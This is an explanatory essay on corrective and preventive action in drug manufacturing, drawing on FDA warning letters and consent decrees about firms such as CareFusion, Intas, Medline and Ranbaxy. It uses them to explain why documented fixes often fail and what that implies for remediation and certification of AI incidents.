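# Failed corrective action in drug manufacturing and what it suggests about AI incident remediation and certification

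## Corrective action and management-system certification explained

Corrective and preventive action (CAPA) is the formal system a manufacturer uses to investigate a failure, remove its cause and check that the failure has stopped. It is usually part of a quality management system, which consists of the policies, roles, procedures and records a firm uses to keep its products to specification. Private auditors certify management systems in many industries, and now also certify AI management systems under the standard ISO/IEC 42001.

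A plant can have every procedure, form and signature that a corrective and preventive action (CAPA) system requires and still see the same fault come back the next month. Drug manufacturing is a good place to study whether firms with documented systems for fixing failures actually fix them, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sends investigators into plants to compare the records with the work, and publishes part of what they find. This matters for AI because a company that announces, after an incident, that it has found and fixed the cause is making the same kind of claim as a drug maker that closes a CAPA file.

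### The CAPA cycle on one example

In March 2026, FDA issued draft guidance on how a drug plant should respond to a Form 483, the list of objectionable conditions an investigator gives the plant at the end of an inspection. The form records what the investigator saw and is not a final finding. The draft is not binding, but it describes a proper investigation in much more detail than the regulations do. FDA (2026) gives a small hypothetical example in which an investigator reports that a plant cleaned one piece of equipment improperly.

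Detection is the first step in the cycle, and the firm has already failed at it here, because an outsider found the problem. FDA suggests that the firm ask why its own quality unit, the department with authority to approve or reject batches, procedures and investigations, had not noticed. A firm that skips this question may fix the cleaning but still depend on inspectors to find the next fault.

The firm then contains the problem by taking the equipment out of use, holding the stock made on it and working out which batches have already shipped. FDA lists measures ranging from extra testing and closer monitoring of complaints to customer notices and recalls.

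FDA's example illustrates how to set the scope of an investigation. Interviews with employees reveal that the plant uses the same deficient procedure on several pieces of equipment. The investigation must then cover all the equipment cleaned that way, all the drugs made on it, and the adequacy of the plant's cleaning procedures in general. If the firm had recleaned only the one machine on the investigator's list, it would have answered the observation but left most of the fault uncorrected.

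FDA's case ends there, so the later steps need some invented detail. Suppose the procedure sets the same rinse time for every vessel, which is long enough for the small vessels but leaves residue of the previous drug in the valves of the large ones. Suppose also that an operator cut the rinse short on the day of the inspection.

The firm now has to find the root cause, meaning a factor that produced the failure and whose removal would prevent a recurrence. There may be several. FDA warns that dealing with the most obvious factor is often not enough. Here that factor is the operator, and retraining him is cheap, quick and easy to document. FDA recommends listing the possible causes and investigating each one separately. It also warns of bias, because tests that can only support the first hypothesis may exclude the real cause. In the example, a firm that tests only whether the retrained operator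 now rinses for the full time will find that he does, but it won't discover that the full time is too short. In *Enhancing Pharmaceutical Product Quality*, a review of CAPA practice in the drug industry, Arunagiri, Kannaiah and Vasanthan (2024) likewise write that retraining alone is not enough to close a CAPA, and that a finding of operator negligence often points to a gap in the system or its procedures.

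Once the firm knows the cause, it chooses and carries out an action. For the large vessels, this could be a longer rinse or a redesigned valve. FDA asks for a realistic, measurable plan in proportion to the risk, with interim measures until the permanent ones are ready. It also recommends that an executive who allocates resources sign the written response, which makes sense if the remedy is a new set of valves. The firm should apply the change in every affected area and verify that it has no unintended consequences. For instance, a longer rinse might leave standing water in which bacteria grow.

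The effectiveness check is a planned test, done after the fix, of whether the problem has stopped. FDA says it "should consist of more than routine sampling and testing", though the draft gives no reason. A plausible reason is that routine testing can miss the problem, as it presumably did here while the valves were dirty. A serious check in this case might swab the valves after each of twenty consecutive cleanings, on different shifts, and compare the results with a residue limit the firm set before taking the first swab.

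Firms can also use a weaker check, and this is probably the point in the cycle where records most easily stop matching conditions in the plant. In the procedure that Arunagiri and colleagues describe, a department head certifies that the actions are complete, and quality assurance staff verify this by reviewing the supporting documents. Arunagiri and colleagues also ask firms to evaluate whether they have dealt with the root cause, but a document review can only confirm that the firm did what it planned. If the plan was to retrain the operator, the training record will be in order even though the residue is still in the valves.

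If the effectiveness check fails, the firm should reopen the investigation. FDA explains that such a failure means the firm identified the wrong cause or that there was more than one. Reopening is unattractive because the firm must admit that a finished investigation was wrong and perhaps that batches released since then are suspect, and it can avoid this by using a lenient check.

### Correction, corrective action and preventive action

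The cycle contains three kinds of action, and much of the later evidence depends on distinguishing them. *Correction* removes the immediate problem but not its cause, as when the firm recleans the dirty vessel and discards the batch made in it. *Corrective action* removes the cause of a failure that has occurred, as when the firm changes the rinse time or the valve. *Preventive action* removes the cause of a failure that has not yet happened, as when the firm examines a sister plant that has had no cleaning failure, finds a procedure there that would not work for next year's stickier product, and rewrites it.

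Drug regulators borrowed these distinctions from the vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). FDA training slides reproduce ISO's note that correction and corrective action are different. Usage is looser in practice. Arunagiri and colleagues, for example, describe a batch that fails because of a packaging defect, and they count its quarantine and recall as part of the corrective action. They call the rewritten packaging procedure preventive, although its purpose is to stop the defect from recurring, which makes it corrective by their own table.

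The distinction between correction and corrective action determines what a firm can report as finished. A plant that counts a recall as corrective action can truthfully record "corrective action complete" without having fixed the cause. Likewise, an AI company that withdraws a faulty model and restores the previous version has made a correction, whatever the company calls it.

### Where the duty comes from

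The duty to investigate problems with finished drugs is set out in a single paragraph of federal regulation, 21 CFR 211.192. The current text, eCFR's *§ 211.192 Production record review*, requires the quality unit to review each batch's production records before release. The firm must thoroughly investigate any unexplained discrepancy and any batch that fails to meet its specifications, even if the batch has already left the plant. It must extend the investigation to other batches and drugs that may share the fault, and keep a written record that includes "the conclusions and followup".

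That paragraph does not use the words "corrective action", but FDA interprets it that way in a footnote to the 2026 draft, which equates appropriate follow-up with corrective and preventive action. The sanction for violating the paragraph is still strong, because US law treats a drug as adulterated if its maker departs from current good manufacturing practice, the rules that include 211.192, even if no one can show a defect in the drug itself.

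FDA's *Q10 Pharmaceutical Quality System* (2009) describes a CAPA system more fully. It is the US edition of a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where drug regulators from several regions agree on common technical guidance. Under Q10, a company should feed complaints, rejected products, recalls, deviations, audits and inspection findings into one system, search for the root cause in a structured way, match the effort to the risk, and evaluate whether its actions were effective. It should also set in advance the criteria for judging a proposed change. But the parts of Q10 that go beyond existing manufacturing rules are optional. So 211.192 clearly requires companies to investigate a failure, but the demand for proof that the fix worked rests largely on guidance.

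Medical devices had a more explicit rule. The former 21 CFR 820.100, as FindLaw reproduces it, required procedures for analysing quality data, with statistical methods where necessary to detect recurring problems, and for investigating causes and identifying the action needed. It also required the manufacturer to verify or validate that the action was effective and did not harm the finished device. FDA's *Medical Devices Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) replaced this rule on 2 February 2026. The amendments incorporated an international standard, ISO 13485, into US law by reference, on the ground that its requirements were substantially similar to the old ones.

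The requirement to check effectiveness remained after the change. Liu (2026), in *Lifecycle answerability for artificial intelligence-enabled medical device software*, traces it to clause 8.5.2 of ISO 13485, which requires manufacturers to analyze causes and review whether the action worked. Liu, a legal scholar, adds that the manufacturer owes this review to its own quality system and auditors, not to the patient or clinician who raised the concern. The CAPA system therefore still counts as compliant even if the person who reported a fault gets no reasoned answer.

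### How certification works

ISO writes standards for management systems but does not certify anyone. Certification bodies are companies that audit a firm against a standard and issue a certificate if it conforms. A certification body may apply to a national accreditor, which assesses whether the body is competent to audit, but only the certification body has the task of judging the firm. Accreditation is optional, though it adds weight to the certificate. Accreditors have no higher authority of the same kind above them and evaluate one another, as the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) describes in *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation organisations*. IAF merged into the new Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated in 2026.

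Certification normally runs on a three-year cycle. In the two-stage initial audit, auditors first review the documents and the firm's readiness, then go on site to see whether staff follow the system. Shorter surveillance audits follow each year, with a recertification audit before the certificate expires. When an auditor finds a nonconformity, meaning a failure to meet a requirement of the standard, the firm must explain the cause and say what it will do about it. The auditor then decides whether the answer is good enough, so each finding starts its own small CAPA cycle.

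Auditors work by sampling. They interview some staff, follow some processes and read some records, but they do not test every product. If a plant has 200 closed CAPA files and ten describe fixes that did not work, an auditor who pulls ten files at random has about a 59 per cent chance of drawing none of the bad ones. Even if the auditor draws a bad file, it may look sound on paper. Auditors can also choose files deliberately, and a good auditor will look into recurring complaints. Government inspectors sample too, so they face the same limit.

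*Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, by IAF and ISO, states that customers should be able to expect a certified firm to analyse the causes of nonconformities and take corrective action to avoid their recurrence. But ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, sets requirements for the management system, not the product, and IAF and ISO state that certification does not necessarily ensure that every product will conform. The two organisations, which sit at the top of the certification system, published the document in July 2009 and wanted every certification auditor to have a copy, according to ANAB's *Expected Outcomes of Accredited Certification*. A general version for all management systems replaced it ten years later.

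IAF and ISO were blunter about food-safety certificates. Their *Joint IAF ISO Expected Outcomes for Certification to ISO 22000* states that a certificate does not mean that the firm will never have to recall a product, or that the certification body has verified full compliance with the law.

### Inspection and certification compared

FDA investigators have a statutory right to enter US drug plants, which cannot choose their inspector. What the investigators find can lead to a warning letter, which is a published demand for correction, and to further legal action. Even if a plant has promised corrective actions, FDA reserves the right to act at any time until they are complete. ISO certification, by contrast, is a commercial service. The firm decides whether to seek it, selects the certification body, agrees the scope of the audit and usually pays for it. The auditor can refuse or withdraw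 the certificate but has no stronger sanction.

The new device rule shows this difference unusually clearly, because FDA adopted the ISO 13485 standard but refused commenters' requests to accept certification in place of its own inspections. FDA replied that outside bodies issue the certificates, and that it neither supervises their auditors nor evaluates their reports. It also could not be sure that the audits covered other device requirements, such as the duty to report certain complaints to the agency. The objection therefore has much more to do with who does the checking than with the content of the standard, which is now US law.

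FDA does rely on some private auditors, however. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, which it runs with regulators from four other countries, FDA may accept a third-party audit in place of a routine inspection. The regulators assess and authorise the auditing companies and continue to oversee them, and FDA relies on the full audit report instead of the certificate. FDA's reply to the commenters gave no figures on how often ordinary certification auditors miss a fault. The agency's refusal shows what a regulator with long experience of quality systems is willing to rely on, which is weaker evidence than a measured failure rate would be.

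Certification has some advantages over FDA inspection. FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation*, a set of questions and answers on the new rule, says that third-party audits take place every year, while the agency schedules inspections according to risk. Private auditors may therefore visit a plant that FDA considers low-risk more often than FDA inspectors do. Until February 2026, the device rules also exempted records of a firm's internal audits and management reviews from routine FDA review. Certification auditors routinely read these records, since the ISO standards require firms to keep them.

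On the whole, though, the drug regime is the stricter of the two, which supports a pessimistic reading of its record. If drug makers leave the causes of problems in place even when inspectors have legal powers, there is little reason to expect better from AI companies whose only outside check is an auditor they hired. But the record can also be read as evidence that outside checking works, at least for finding faults, because outsiders found these failures by going into the plant, comparing the file with the equipment and writing down the discrepancy. On that reading, it is an argument for giving AI companies similar inspectors.

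The published letters can show in detail how corrective action fails, but not how often, because they are a selected sample. FDA writes one when it finds significant violations, so a plant that traced its residue to the valves, replaced them and had no further trouble would give the agency no reason to write. Estimating how often corrective action fails requires inspection statistics and studies that follow the same plants over time.

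## What FDA warning letters say about failed corrective action

On 30 April 2026, FDA sent a warning letter to the chief executive of Becton, Dickinson and Company (BD), a large American maker of medical products. The letter concerned a plant in El Paso, Texas, which BD owns through its subsidiary CareFusion 213. FDA's *Warning Letter CareFusion 213, LLC* (2026) is a useful first case because the plant had opened investigations, named causes and recalled a product lot, and FDA still judged its corrective actions ineffective. The published letter does not name the product or several of the materials because FDA removes confidential commercial information before publication.

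### The CareFusion letter

The plant seals a drug solution in ampoules, sterilises it, and assembles and packages the finished product. Since September 2023 it had received more than 2,500 complaints, including reports of foreign particles, suspected mould, missing parts and faulty package seals. FDA does not give the number of units sold, so readers cannot calculate a defect rate. FDA objected to how the firm investigated the complaints.

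One complaint concerned black specks and possible mould on a sterile product. The firm decided that the most likely root cause was particles from the manufacturing environment, which hardly counts as a cause because it doesn't identify the surface, machine or person that shed them. FDA found that the firm had not looked closely enough at cleaning, maintenance or staff practices, and had not checked other lots from the same equipment. The firm ended its investigation by stating that "a project has been opened to further investigate the reported issue", but had no evidence that anyone had started the project. In another case the firm blamed vibrating equipment for two defects, did not check other batches from that equipment, and left a third defect, illegible printing, out of the investigation.

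The most serious failure came to light in stability testing, in which a firm tests stored samples of a drug at intervals over its shelf life. One lot failed a sterility test. The firm recalled it and traced the failure to defects in a sealing material, which had breached the sterile barrier. This investigation was much better than those in the complaint files. The supplier then told the firm that such defects were inherent in the material and that it could not eliminate them entirely. The firm also established that it had no criteria for spotting them during production. It therefore had good reason to expect the defect again and knew that nothing on the line would catch it. It found the defect in several other batches that contained the same lot of sealing material, but it did not examine batches with other lots from the same supplier.

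FDA inspected the plant in October 2025, and the firm replied in November. By then it had hired a consultant to review its quality system, revised its complaint procedures, given its investigators more training and begun a review of past complaints. It had also extended the sterility investigation to all lots of the sealing material. Its staff inspected retained samples, found more of the defects but no further sterility failures, and concluded that the problem was limited to the recalled lot.

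FDA called this reply inadequate. A defect that the supplier cannot eliminate is not isolated to one lot, and the firm had not explained how it would detect the next breach before the product left the plant. The firm had widened its investigation only after FDA pointed out the gaps, and it did not explain why it had waited or how its quality unit had let so many weak investigations through. FDA did not show that any other lot was non-sterile, and the firm could fairly point out that it had looked and found none. But finding the same defect in other lots is evidence against the firm's conclusion, and clean retained samples support that conclusion only weakly, as the arithmetic below shows.

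A second violation concerned how the plant checked its sterilisation cycle. The test involves putting a known quantity of hardy bacterial spores through the cycle and then trying to grow them. If nothing grows, the cycle has presumably killed them. The plant prepared the spores itself but had not counted them since validating the preparation method in 2015. Its written procedure stated that no count was necessary because the method was validated. FDA pointed out that without a count, "no growth" could also mean that there were too few live spores to begin with. The firm answered that it had since counted the spores in recent preparations and that its cycle settings ensured a reproducible process. FDA replied that this assumed the earlier preparations had contained enough spores, which was the point in question.

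The third violation was poor cleaning. Investigators saw residue on vents, walls and equipment in areas that the logs listed as clean. The firm identified the residue and argued that its existing controls would catch any contaminated product. FDA answered that the customer complaints contradicted this, and that identifying the residue did not explain why the cleaning procedure had let it build up.

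FDA largely demands that outsiders redo the firm's investigations. The firm must commission independent assessments of its investigation system and its CAPA programme, and an independent review of three years of complaint investigations. Where the firm blamed something outside its control, such as user error, the reviewers must judge whether the evidence was conclusive. Where it found no cause, they must look for one in the production records, equipment and raw materials. FDA also asks for several years of data on every type of defect, tests of retained samples from all unexpired batches, and either a plan to sterilise the products in their final form or a justification for not doing so.

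FDA had cited the same plant in 2016 for inadequate investigations of product failures, and in 2023 for weak laboratory controls and poor building upkeep. FDA treats the later findings as proof that executive oversight is inadequate. The 2016 citation is the most relevant here because the firm must have promised at least some improvement in its investigations then, and nine years later FDA found them inadequate again.

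### Where the process breaks down

Letters to other firms in 2025 and 2026 describe failures at each stage of the CAPA cycle, starting with investigations that find no cause. Jabil, a contract manufacturer, fills sterile injectable drugs at a plant in Cockeysville, Maryland. FDA's *Warning Letter Jabil Inc* (2026), dated 27 August, describes a batch that failed its sterility test because of a fungus. The firm rejected the batch, which was a correction, and recorded the root cause as "undetermined". A careful search can find no cause, but FDA said the firm had not thoroughly examined how the fungus could have travelled through the clean areas, whether on people or materials, through the ventilation or because of poor disinfection.

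Jabil's staff also overlooked earlier mould at the plant. In June 2025 they found mould on a filling line and wrote in the investigation that there had never been such a finding in that line's most critical zone. But the plant had recovered the same species on the same line in March 2024, and FDA found that fungal recoveries had risen significantly since 2023. Investigators who treat each recurrence as the first occurrence have no reason to ask why the last fix did not work.

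Other firms name a cause but cannot support it. Intas Pharmaceuticals makes tablets at Dehradun, India, and had been getting low potency results for one product since 2023. According to FDA's *Warning Letter Intas Pharmaceuticals Limited* (2026), dated 30 March, the firm changed how it processed the batches and how it prepared samples for testing, but the low results continued. It then threw out one low result as a "solution preparation error", although its own first-stage laboratory review had rated the sample preparation satisfactory. It planned no training for the analyst, which would be odd if it believed the analyst had made a mistake. Blaming the laboratory is tempting because a laboratory error invalidates the test result, which then no longer counts against the drug.

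Intas replied that the old test had failed to extract all the active ingredient from the tablets, so part of the apparent loss of strength came from the test itself. It then tested all the distributed batches still within their shelf life, and all of them passed. If the firm is right about the extraction, many of the tablets may have been at full strength all along. FDA was not satisfied, because two batches had failed even under the revised method and the firm had not explained how it came to validate a faulty test. FDA's *Somerset Therapeutics Private Limited* (2025) describes a more general problem, in which the firm's investigations lacked data to support the causes it assigned.

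Firms often search less widely for faults they consider less dangerous, and a low rating can lead them not to search at all. In August 2025, Fresenius Medical Care began investigating leaking bags of dialysis solution after complaints that eventually covered about 156 bags. Fierce Pharma's *Fresenius unit dinged in FDA warning letter flagging 'complaint trend' from customers* reports that FDA's letter of 25 August 2026 followed an inspection of the firm's plant in Ogden, Utah, and that leaks carried a risk of peritonitis, an infection inside the abdomen. The trade summary *When "Undetermined" is not an Answer* says the firm's own risk matrix recommended the highest severity level, but the firm chose the lowest and listed the potential harm as "damage of property". It reasoned that patients would notice a leak, partly because fluid would collect in the outer wrapping. When it re-examined part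 of one batch after the inspection, it found perforated bags without much fluid in the wrapping. The firm then decided on a recall and revised its risk procedure. FDA still wanted better detection of leaking bags on the production line, and suggested replacing the printing technology that the firm believed had made the holes.

FDA's *Absolutely Natural* (30 December 2025) describes a firm that rejected a contaminated batch but did not adequately assess the cause or extend the investigation to other batches. The firm's reply included a revised procedure for failed test results that now covered root-cause determination, which suggests that the old procedure had not required it.

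The same gap can exist between sites. Medline's plant in Waukegan, Illinois, receives a bulk material from another Medline site in Hartland, Wisconsin. FDA's *Warning Letter Medline Inc* (2026), dated 28 May, notes that investigators working for the firm had found the bacterium *Bacillus cereus* at both sites, and that FDA had also cited Hartland for inadequate investigations. Waukegan had isolated objectionable microorganisms, including *B. cereus*, from finished products about nine times between June 2023 and August 2025.

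Medline had identified causes. In its investigations since 2023, it had repeatedly traced contamination to one source, and in others it had blamed poor hygiene by operators and failures to clean equipment properly. Its reply to FDA cited retraining, cleaning procedures and other measures it had already begun. FDA answered that the firm had tried similar measures before without success and had not explained why they failed. FDA thought the design of the plant and the process was at fault, which retraining would not fix. Medline had by then suspended production of the drug, and it promised to verify its fixes before restarting.

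The limits of retraining are even clearer at K.C. Pharmaceuticals, which makes sterile over-the-counter drugs in Pomona, California. Its operators work through a barrier that separates them from the sterile filling area. FDA's *Warning Letter K.C. Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (2026), dated 12 August, describes operators leaning their upper bodies into that area. Shorter operators opened the barrier to get to hard-to-reach spots that taller ones could apparently reach without opening it. The firm promised to retrain the operators, revise its procedures and bring in consultants. Retraining doesn't help shorter operators reach those spots, however, and FDA criticised the firm for not reconsidering the design of the line. FDA had sent K.C. a warning letter about similar violations in August 2023, and in 2026 it concluded that the firm's corrective actions had been "neither effective nor durable".

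*FDA warns drugmakers in US, Japan and India for GMP issues*, from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, describes another maker of sterile over-the-counter drugs with the same problem. Its filling line failed at least six media fills between November 2022 and February 2025. In a media fill, staff run the line with a nutrient broth in place of the drug, so that any microbe that gets in will visibly grow. FDA found that the firm's fixes after these failures had not addressed the basic design of the process.

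Even a well-chosen corrective action has no effect if nobody carries it out. FDA found in 2026 that K.C. Pharmaceuticals had still not completed commitments it made at a meeting with the agency in January 2025. False laboratory records can also hide a failed fix, because firms usually rely on the laboratory to find out whether a fix has worked. FDA's *Warning Letter Laboratorios Jaloma S.A. de C.V* (2026), dated 22 May, describes a microbiologist at the firm in Guadalajara, Mexico, who admitted under questioning to recording routine samples that nobody had taken. The microbiologist also admitted to counting bacterial colonies before the required incubation time was up, which gives slow-growing microbes less chance to appear. The letter concerns false test records, not a false CAPA file, but if a laboratory records samples it never took, every effectiveness check that relies on it will pass.

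Hikal, which makes active ingredients at Jigani in India, took corrective action without a real check on whether it worked. Customers had sent about 22 complaints of metal contamination since 2020. In one investigation, the firm thought its cleaning might have left particles behind but concluded that it had found no exact root cause. It also called the particles technically unavoidable, citing an industry standard that applies to inactive ingredients and does not cover dirt left by incomplete cleaning. Another customer complained of foreign material in eight lots, which the firm found it had made after putting corrective actions in place for similar complaints. FDA's *Warning Letter Hikal Limited* (2025), dated 20 August, reports about 28 further complaints of foreign material after the firm completed its investigation of those lots.

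Those complaints amounted to an effectiveness check, which the fix failed. Yet in its risk assessment, Hikal gave this kind of failure the lowest probability of occurring. The number 28 calls for some caution because "foreign material" is a broad term. Hikal traced some particles to a supplier's drums and lids, so the later complaints may not all have had the same cause. But Hikal kept using that supplier while complaints continued, and suspended it only after the inspection.

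The quality unit has the authority to stop all of this, but in these cases it usually gave its approval. FDA's *Warning Letter OraLabs, Inc* (2026), dated 11 March, describes a contract manufacturer in Colorado that found a microbial count above the limit in one product and identified *Bacillus cereus*. The firm invalidated the result because the organism was not one of the pathogens named on the product's certificate of analysis. In other cases, it argued that its products do not support microbial growth, even though its own tests had found microbes in them. The quality unit released the lots. The firm promised to evaluate its procedures, add documentation and train employees. FDA replied that these promises did not show the firm could now investigate a failure properly.

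### How a useless fix passes its check

Suppose a fault affects 2 per cent of a plant's batches at random, and the firm's fix does nothing. The firm plans to watch the next 25 batches and close the file if all are clean. Each batch still has a 98 per cent chance of being clean, so the chance that the useless fix passes the check is 0.98^25, or about 60 per cent.

To bring that chance below 5 per cent, the firm needs *n* clean batches in a row, where 0.98^*n* < 0.05. This means *n* > ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3, or 149 batches. At two batches a week, 25 batches take about three months and 149 take almost a year and a half. Few managers will want to keep a file open that long, especially when an inspector is waiting for a response.

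The short check is only weak evidence that the fix worked. Suppose a quality manager initially thinks the fix is equally likely to be perfect or useless. A perfect fix always gives 25 clean batches, and a useless one does so 60 per cent of the time. After 25 clean batches, the probability that the fix is useless falls from 50 per cent to 0.60 / (1 + 0.60), or about 38 per cent. After 149 clean batches, it is about 5 per cent.

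The longer check can also pass a partial fix. If the fix only halves the fault rate, to 1 per cent, the chance of 149 clean batches is still 0.99^149, or about 22 per cent, and the firm would then close the corrective action with faults continuing at half the original rate.

This assumes that the firm recognises every bad batch, which is often false for sterile drugs. FDA warned CareFusion and Medline not to rely on tests of the finished product, because the samples are small and contamination does not spread evenly. If one unit in a thousand in a bad batch is non-sterile, a laboratory that tests 20 units will miss the contamination about 98 per cent of the time. If 2 per cent of batches are bad in this way and the fix has done nothing, the chance of 149 passing results in a row is about 94 per cent. This is why CareFusion's retained samples could not support the claim that only one lot was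 affected, and why Medline's statement that it had released no batch with failing results could not settle the matter.

Retesting a batch until it passes lets more bad batches through. RAPS's *FDA warns drugmakers over contamination controls, inadequate investigations* reports that Spa De Soleil, a firm in Sun Valley, California, kept testing to obtain passing results. If a test catches a bad batch 80 per cent of the time, a single test lets through 20 per cent of bad batches. If the laboratory may test up to three times and accept any pass, that figure rises to 49 per cent, assuming the tests are independent.

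Faults also tend to cluster, and when they do, consecutive batches are not independent trials. Mould may be worse in a humid season, and defective sealing material arrives in lots. A plant that makes 25 batches from a single good lot of material learns very little about the supplier's other lots. A serious check would have to cover several lots and at least a full year.

A firm that knows how a rare failure comes about can look for an earlier, more common step on the way to it instead of waiting for the failure itself. CareFusion found defects in the sealing material in several batches but reported only one sterility failure. Suppose the defect had appeared in 20 per cent of batches before the fix. Then 14 consecutive batches without it would be enough evidence that the fix had reduced the defect, since an unchanged rate would produce such a run only about 4 per cent of the time (0.8^14).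 The firm could also test its inspection by sending deliberately defective units down the line. If the inspectors caught 59 out of 59, a true miss rate of 5 per cent or more would be unlikely, since it would produce that result less than 5 per cent of the time. Both methods require the firm to understand the cause, so a firm that has recorded the cause as "undetermined" can only count batches without the failure, which takes longer.

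### Poor method, poor incentives or concealment

These failures may occur because the firm doesn't know how to investigate, because it prefers not to find an expensive answer, or because someone is hiding the facts. FDA's letters record what firms did but rarely why, so sorting the cases by cause is partly guesswork.

Poor method is the easiest cause to document. CareFusion seems to have left spores uncounted through a misunderstanding, since it wrote the mistake into its own procedure, where any inspector could read it. Hikal had not properly tested whether its metal detector could find the metal that most of its equipment was made of. At Jabil, an analyst swabbed too little of a surface while monitoring for microbes, and the firm then cited its monitoring data as evidence of no adverse trend. None of these errors required bad faith, and better training or statistics might well have prevented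 them.

Incentives are a more natural explanation where customers determined how much a firm investigated or tested. FDA found that K.C. Pharmaceuticals had investigated complaints according to which client was involved, not how severe the complaint was. OraLabs confirmed that it tested for microbes only when a customer asked for it. K.C. also continued to release products after failed media fills in June, September and November 2024, and did not recall the drugs it had made in that period until February 2026. Incentives may also explain the rating of a leaking dialysis bag as damage to property, since a higher rating would have pointed towards a recall. But the firm gave reasons for its rating, and the weakness of those reasons does not prove a commercial motive.

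The strongest evidence of concealment comes from laboratories. Ava, a drug maker in Willowbrook, Illinois, tested samples with chromatographs, instruments that separate a mixture and measure its components. Before the official runs, analysts ran what they called trial injections of the actual product. FDA's *Warning Letter Ava Inc* (2026), dated 14 April, describes one sample that failed specification in the trial runs. The analyst tested it again in the official run and reported only the passing result. FDA concluded that the laboratory generally reported passing trial results and disregarded unfavourable ones. Investigators also found deleted test sequences in a computer's recycle bin.

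Ava replied that the trial injections were meant to check the instrument's condition, and that the operator had broken company procedure by not recording them or telling a supervisor. This is partly right for one type of instrument, because Ava had removed trial injections from the procedure for that type in 2022. For the other type, the written procedure required a trial injection and excluded it from the raw data, so Ava was blaming the operator for a practice its own procedure had encouraged. Ava's laboratory unit had also been giving final quality approval to finished products since at least 2023, although company rules required a separate group to do it. Ava attributed this to staff turnover.

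At Intas, investigators found written messages in which a quality assurance employee asked a software vendor to change an electronic batch record. One change replaced the identification number of the person who had dispensed the material, and it was not recorded in the audit trail, the automatic log of changes. Intas says the vendor only corrected inaccuracies. This may be true, but the missing log entry makes it hard to check. The Laboratorios Jaloma case is clearer because the microbiologist admitted the false entries, though FDA does not establish whether managers knew of them before the inspection.

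The three explanations call for different remedies. Teaching root-cause analysis would help an analyst who lacks the skill, but not a firm that avoids the answer because of what a recall would cost. The explanations also differ in what an outside auditor is likely to notice. A careful reader of the files could have found Hikal's missing root cause, CareFusion's spore procedure and OraLabs's dismissal of a failed result, because the firms' own documents showed them. Nobody could have discovered from Jaloma's sampling records alone that the samples did not exist, and FDA found out by questioning the microbiologist. At Jabil, investigators compared a batch record listing 12 occasions on which operators had reached into the filling area or otherwise intervened with other records that indicated about 200. An auditor who only reads documents can therefore catch a good deal of poor method, but will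 catch concealment only when the false records happen to disagree with others.

### The firm's side

Nearly everything known about these cases comes from FDA. The letters include the firms' replies to the inspection findings only as FDA quotes or paraphrases them, usually before "Your response is inadequate". A firm may have sent hundreds of pages of data that FDA reduced to a sentence. In the 2008 edition of its procedures manual, FDA described a warning letter as "informal and advisory" and did not consider it a final action that a firm could sue over. So no court has reviewed these accounts, and a firm that disagrees has more to gain from satisfying the agency than from arguing with it in public.

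The letters are also out of date by the time they appear. FDA inspected the CareFusion plant in October 2025 and wrote its warning letter six months later, after receiving further correspondence that it acknowledges but does not describe. Some of the fixes it called inadequate may have improved in the meantime.

FDA also reuses its wording. It told CareFusion that procedural updates and training alone do not address systemic failures, and repeated that sentence almost word for word in its letter to Jabil four months later. The observations about mould, spores and sealing material are specific to each plant, but counting the repeated sentence as two separate diagnoses would be a mistake.

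Finally, the cases are selected for failure and come from a narrow part of FDA's correspondence, the letters about plants. Hartmann and Oestreich (2026), in *Trends In FDA FY 2025 Warning Letters*, counted 303 letters about drugs and biological products in fiscal year 2025, and only 135 of them followed an inspection. Most of the others concerned websites, labels and advertising.

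## What happened at companies after the promised fix

A warning letter describes a plant at one moment, usually when FDA is unconvinced by the firm's latest reply. Only the next inspection, or the one after that, shows whether the promised fix held. Two Indian drug makers, Ranbaxy Laboratories and Sun Pharmaceutical Industries (Sun Pharma), have public records long enough to show this. Sun Pharma, the largest drug company in India, completed its purchase of Ranbaxy in March 2015. FDA's *Regulatory Actions Against Ranbaxy and Sun Pharma* lists letters, import bans and court cases against the two from 2002 to 2023.

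Ranbaxy had given FDA false data at its older plants. Sun's plant at Halol, in Gujarat, satisfied FDA in 2018 after a warning letter, but FDA placed it under an import ban in 2022. The plant at Mohali, which Sun took over from Ranbaxy, came closest to a recovery. FDA banned its drugs in 2013, let it resume operations in 2017 and listed nothing further against it until 2023.

### Ranbaxy's false records

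FDA warned Ranbaxy about a site in Princeton, New Jersey, in October 2002 and about its plant at Paonta Sahib, in northern India, in June 2006. BioPharm International's *Ranbaxy signs consent decree FDA* reports that federal officials searched the company's New Jersey offices in 2007. In September 2008, FDA sent warning letters about a plant at Dewas and a second unit at Paonta Sahib, and placed drugs from both locations under import alert the same day.

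An import alert lets US officials refuse a plant's shipments without examining each one. Normally FDA has to find something wrong with a shipment to refuse it, but under an alert officials can keep the plant's drugs out until the firm shows that the plant complies. This makes import alerts a powerful tool against foreign plants, over which US courts have little direct power, but they don't apply to plants in the United States.

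In February 2009, FDA accused Ranbaxy of falsifying data and test results at Paonta Sahib and applied its Application Integrity Policy, under which it stops reviewing drug applications that rest on suspect data. That December, FDA sent Ranbaxy another warning letter, this one about a plant in Gloversville, New York, which the company later closed.

Ranbaxy signed a consent decree in December 2011, and the Justice Department filed it in court the next month. A consent decree is a settlement that becomes a court order once a judge approves it, so a firm that breaks one can be held in contempt of court, while a firm that ignores a warning letter risks further action by FDA. According to the Department of Justice's *US files consent decree permanent injunction against pharmaceutical Ranbaxy Laboratories*, Ranbaxy had to hire an outside expert to review the affected plants and audit the drug applications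 that used data from them. It also had to withdraw any application that contained false data, set up a separate office of data reliability, and hire an outside auditor for the years ahead.

The trade publication Pink Sheet noted that such decrees commonly require an independent manufacturing expert, but that this one differed in its measures on data. Those measures quickly had consequences, and by August 2012 FDA had withdrawn 27 of Ranbaxy's generic drug applications at the company's request, according to Gaffney (2012), in *Citing Consent Decree, Ranbaxy Withdraws Dozens of Generic Drug Registrations*.

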